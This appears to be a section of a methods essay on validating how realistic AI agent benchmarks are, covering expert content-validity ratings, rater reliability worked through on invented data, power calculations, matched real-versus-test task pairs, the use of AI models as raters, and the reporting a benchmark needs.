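Before using the scales, the evaluator should ask people who do the target work whether the conditions are the right ones. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarize their answers in 1975. Each expert calls an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary", and the content validity ratio is

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 0 if half of them do and 1 if all of them do. If 9 of 10 experts call dependence on other people essential, its ratio is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.8.

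Lawshe kept an item only if experts flipping coins would reach this much agreement less than 5% of the time. In *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, Ayre and Scally (2014) calculated the exact thresholds: 9 of 10 experts, 10 of 12, 10 of 13, and 12 of 15. They advise against using a 2012 table whose thresholds are too low.

Coin flipping is a weak baseline for expert agreement, because experts may call most items essential. If each expert had a 70% chance of approving any item, at least 9 of 10 experts would approve a worthless item about 15% of the time. Adding a few plausible but irrelevant items would show how readily a panel approves.

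The ratio also can't show what is missing from a list. Mokkink and colleagues therefore recommend judging comprehensiveness as well as relevance, for instance by asking experts whether anything is missing. Experts on financial reporting might point out that the six conditions don't include who has the authority to approve the figures. Ratings that cluster at one end of a scale are another warning sign. If most of the sampled work were rated level 5, the scale would need finer distinctions there.

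### Who rates, and what they see

Raters should have experience doing the target work and no stake in the benchmark. They practice on tasks outside the study, discuss their disagreements, and then each rate the study tasks independently and in random order. Rating some tasks again a few weeks later would show how consistent each rater is.

Raters shouldn't see model scores, which could bias their ratings. Rewriting work tasks and test tasks in the same format would help hide which are which, although raters will still recognize some.

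The order in which raters see the materials can also affect their ratings, because an unclear request can look obvious to someone who already knows the correct answer. Raters could first see only what the agent sees and rate how ambiguous the request is. They would then receive the scoring rules and a reference solution so they could judge whether the scorer enforces requirements that the agent couldn't have discovered.

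### How many raters? An invented example

Suppose three raters rate 40 tasks on the five-level scale for dependence on other people. The data below are invented. To keep the table short, each row covers four tasks with identical ratings.

| Tasks | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 17–20 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
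| 21–24 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 25–28 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 29–32 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 33–36 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 37–40 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

All three raters agree on only four tasks. Rater C's ratings average 3.0 and rater B's only 1.9, so part of the disagreement comes from how each rater uses the scale in general.

An analysis of variance separates the sources of disagreement. The mean squares are 2.99 for tasks, 12.40 for raters and 0.71 for the residual. Each task has three ratings, so the variance between tasks is (2.99 − 0.71) / 3 = 0.76. Each rater rated 40 tasks, so the variance between raters' overall levels is (12.40 − 0.71) / 40 = 0.29. The residual variance of 0.71 includes cases where one rater saw something different in a particular task.

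If k raters rate every task, the reliability of their average for putting tasks in order is

0.76 / (0.76 + 0.71/k)

For deciding whether a task reaches a fixed level, differences in the raters' overall levels also count as error:

0.76 / (0.76 + (0.29 + 0.71)/k)

| Raters | Ordering tasks | Comparing tasks with a fixed level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
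| 4 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

To reach a reliability of 0.80, the evaluator needs four raters to order the tasks but six to apply a cutoff. Comparing a benchmark with a sample of work is more like ordering, because if the same people rate both sets, a generous rater raises both averages. If four raters rated 40 work tasks and 40 test tasks, and the variances were the same in each set, the difference between the average levels would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 levels.

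A pilot with 40 tasks and three raters gives only a rough estimate of how many raters are needed. The 95% confidence interval for one rater's reliability in ordering tasks runs from 0.33 to 0.69, so anywhere from two to eight raters might be needed. Three raters are also too few to estimate well how much raters in general differ in strictness, so a pilot with more raters and fewer tasks may be a better use of the same hours. The evaluator should repeat the calculation for each condition and choose the number of raters based on the least reliable one.

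### Do the ratings improve predictions?

Reliable ratings can still be useless for predicting what agents will do. One test is whether they add anything to human completion time, which already predicts much of agents' success. METR's formula can be extended to include the six conditions:

p = σ( β (log h − log t) − γ₁x₁ − … − γ₆x₆ )

As before, h is the agent's time horizon and t is the human completion time. Each x is how many levels a task is above level 1 on one condition, and each γ is how much one level reduces the agent's chances. Suppose completion time alone predicts a 60% chance of success, the task is at level 5 for dependence on others, and γ for that condition is 0.3. Including the condition lowers the prediction to 31%. If the agent then fails, the squared error is 0.10 instead of 0.36.

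Such ratings could help explain why some tasks are harder for many models than their length suggests. Kwa and colleagues found that after adjusting for task length, models' results on individual tasks still had an average correlation of 0.38 with each other. This shared difficulty might, however, come from unfamiliar subject matter instead of any of the six conditions.

The evaluator should publish the ratings and estimate the γ values before the test begins, then use models released later. This prevents the evaluator from choosing whichever conditions happen to fit the results. The evaluator could use half of the tasks to estimate each new model's time horizon and the other half to compare predictions made with and without the ratings.

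The number of tasks required depends on the size of the effect. Stata's *power onecorrelation*, the manual for a statistics program, uses an approximation from which the number of tasks follows:

n = 3 + ( (1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh r )²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a correlation of 0.3, arctanh r is 0.31 and n is 85. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) also gives 85, and it gives 783 for a correlation of 0.1. Testing six conditions together takes about 97 tasks if they explain 13% of the variation, a share Cohen calls a medium effect.

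These task counts are minimums, because errors in either the ratings or the agents' results weaken the observed correlation. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.81 and the agents' results 0.80, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.24, and detecting it takes 133 tasks. Running each task more times reduces the error in the agents' results. With eight attempts, the success rate on a task that an agent completes half the time has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Near-copies of a task don't count as separate tasks, so Kwa and colleagues give less weight to tasks from large families.

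### Matched pairs of test and workplace tasks

To show that a rating measures realism, the evaluator needs pairs of a real task and a test version of it, because predicting success on other test tasks isn't enough. An agent does both tasks in each pair, and the person who requested the real work judges the results without knowing which is which. If the rating is valid, success should differ more in pairs whose conditions differ more. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the two differences would again take about 85 pairs.

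The same pairs show whether the test overestimates the agent's success rate. Only pairs in which the agent succeeds at one version and fails at the other help detect this. By Cohen's figures, 30 such pairs are enough if the agent succeeds at the test version in three quarters of them. For example, if the agent succeeds only at the test version in 30% of all pairs and only at the real version in 10%, the test overestimates its success rate by 20 percentage points, and 75 pairs in total would be enough to detect this.

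For safety, the agent and an employee might both do the same real work, with the company using only the employee's version. But the agent's mistakes would then have no consequences, so this method can't fully test the effect of harmful mistakes.

A third version of each task could show why an agent fails. Singh and colleagues, who change one condition without telling the agent, also tried telling it what had changed but not what to do about it. They calculate the share of the lost performance that this recovers:

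recovered share = (success when told − success when not told) / (original success − success when not told)

If a change lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 50%, and telling the agent about the change raises it to 70%, two thirds of the loss is recovered. Most of the loss would then come from failing to identify the change, not from being unable to handle it. In the tests, telling agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss.

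There are too few models for a useful comparison of their benchmark scores with their overall results at work, although this would take fewer resources. By the formula above, ten models give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.79 or higher. Ten models from three companies also provide less information than ten independent ones, because models from one company share data and training methods. Comparing benchmarks has the same problem. To show that more realistic benchmarks better predict performance at work, an evaluator would need dozens of benchmarks, each with its own study of that performance. Matched pairs avoid this problem by making each task a separate observation.

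### AI models as raters

Having an AI model rate tasks would save most of the labor. The best available comparison concerns completion times, whose true values can be recorded. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, a report for Anthropic, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks and compared its time estimates with the recorded times.

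| Who estimated | Rank correlation with recorded times | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On the logarithmic scale, the developers' estimates explain 45% of the variation and the model's explain 21%. Tamkin and McCrory describe the model as only slightly worse than the developers, which is true of the rankings but not on this scale. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the model, because the developers knew the software and had seen how long similar tasks took. The model did better than the older Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may do better still.

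People's estimates of how long a task takes can also be far off. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on four SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had assumed an engineer who had already had a few hours to get to know the code, which may explain some of the difference.

The model's estimates were much more consistent than accurate. In a separate test on 1,800 conversations, they correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 across different wordings of the question. Asking one model repeatedly therefore does not replace asking several raters.

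Its estimates were also too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. A realism rater with the same bias would rate tasks too close to the middle of the scale, making a benchmark look more like real work than it is. If it halved all differences, a gap of 1.5 levels between the benchmark and real work would appear as 0.75. An evaluator could correct this by having people rate a sample of the tasks and adjusting the model's ratings to match.

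More seriously, an AI rater may share the weaknesses of the models under test. A model that doesn't notice the second meaning of an ambiguous request could rate the request as clear and then fail the task, which would hide the effect of ambiguity. So people should rate at least 40 tasks from each benchmark on every condition, and the evaluator should use an AI model only for the conditions on which its ratings match their average. Models from different companies would make a better panel than several copies of one model, though they may still have learned the same habits.

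### Cost, gaming and changing models

The ratings take relatively little time. Four people who spend half an hour on each of 80 tasks need 160 hours in total, whereas the more than 800 timed human attempts used by Kwa and colleagues took 2,529 hours. The matched pairs take far more work, because someone has to build a test version of each real task and experts have to judge the results. Small benchmark makers could skip the pairs and rely on a shared study of the same kind of work, but they should then say that no one has validated their own tasks.

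Once buyers care about a realism rating, benchmark makers will have a reason to inflate it. Requiring tasks to match sampled work removes the incentive to make them as messy as possible, but a maker could still choose target work that suits its existing tasks. Naming the target work before building the benchmark makes this harder.

Makers could also meet the wording of a level but not its intent. For example, splitting a file between two simulated colleagues who instantly send whatever the agent asks for would earn level 4 for dependence, although real colleagues might be slow or misunderstand the question. Outside raters may notice this. The evaluator can also test for it by giving the agent both halves at the start. If the agent's success rate doesn't change, the colleagues add nothing to the test for that agent.

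Models change faster than anyone can complete a large study, so some parts of the design need regular updates. A rating describes a task and the work it stands for, so it remains correct when a new model comes out. The γ values describe how models respond to each condition, so they need updating with every generation of models. Once agents complete nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to predict, and the evaluator needs harder tasks from the same kind of work. The work also changes as people hand parts of it to AI, so the sample of real tasks needs renewing, perhaps every year or two.

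### What a benchmark should report

- The target work, how the evaluator sampled it, and which parts the benchmark leaves out.
- The levels of the test tasks and the work tasks on each condition, and how far they overlap.
- Who rated the tasks, what they saw, and how reliable their ratings were on each condition.
- Which ratings came from AI models, and how well these matched people's ratings.
- How long people took on the tasks, and how well those people knew the work.
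- How believable the tasks were to the models tested, as a separate result.
- Any comparison of scores with results in real work, including the models, the dates and the margin of error, or a statement that there is none.
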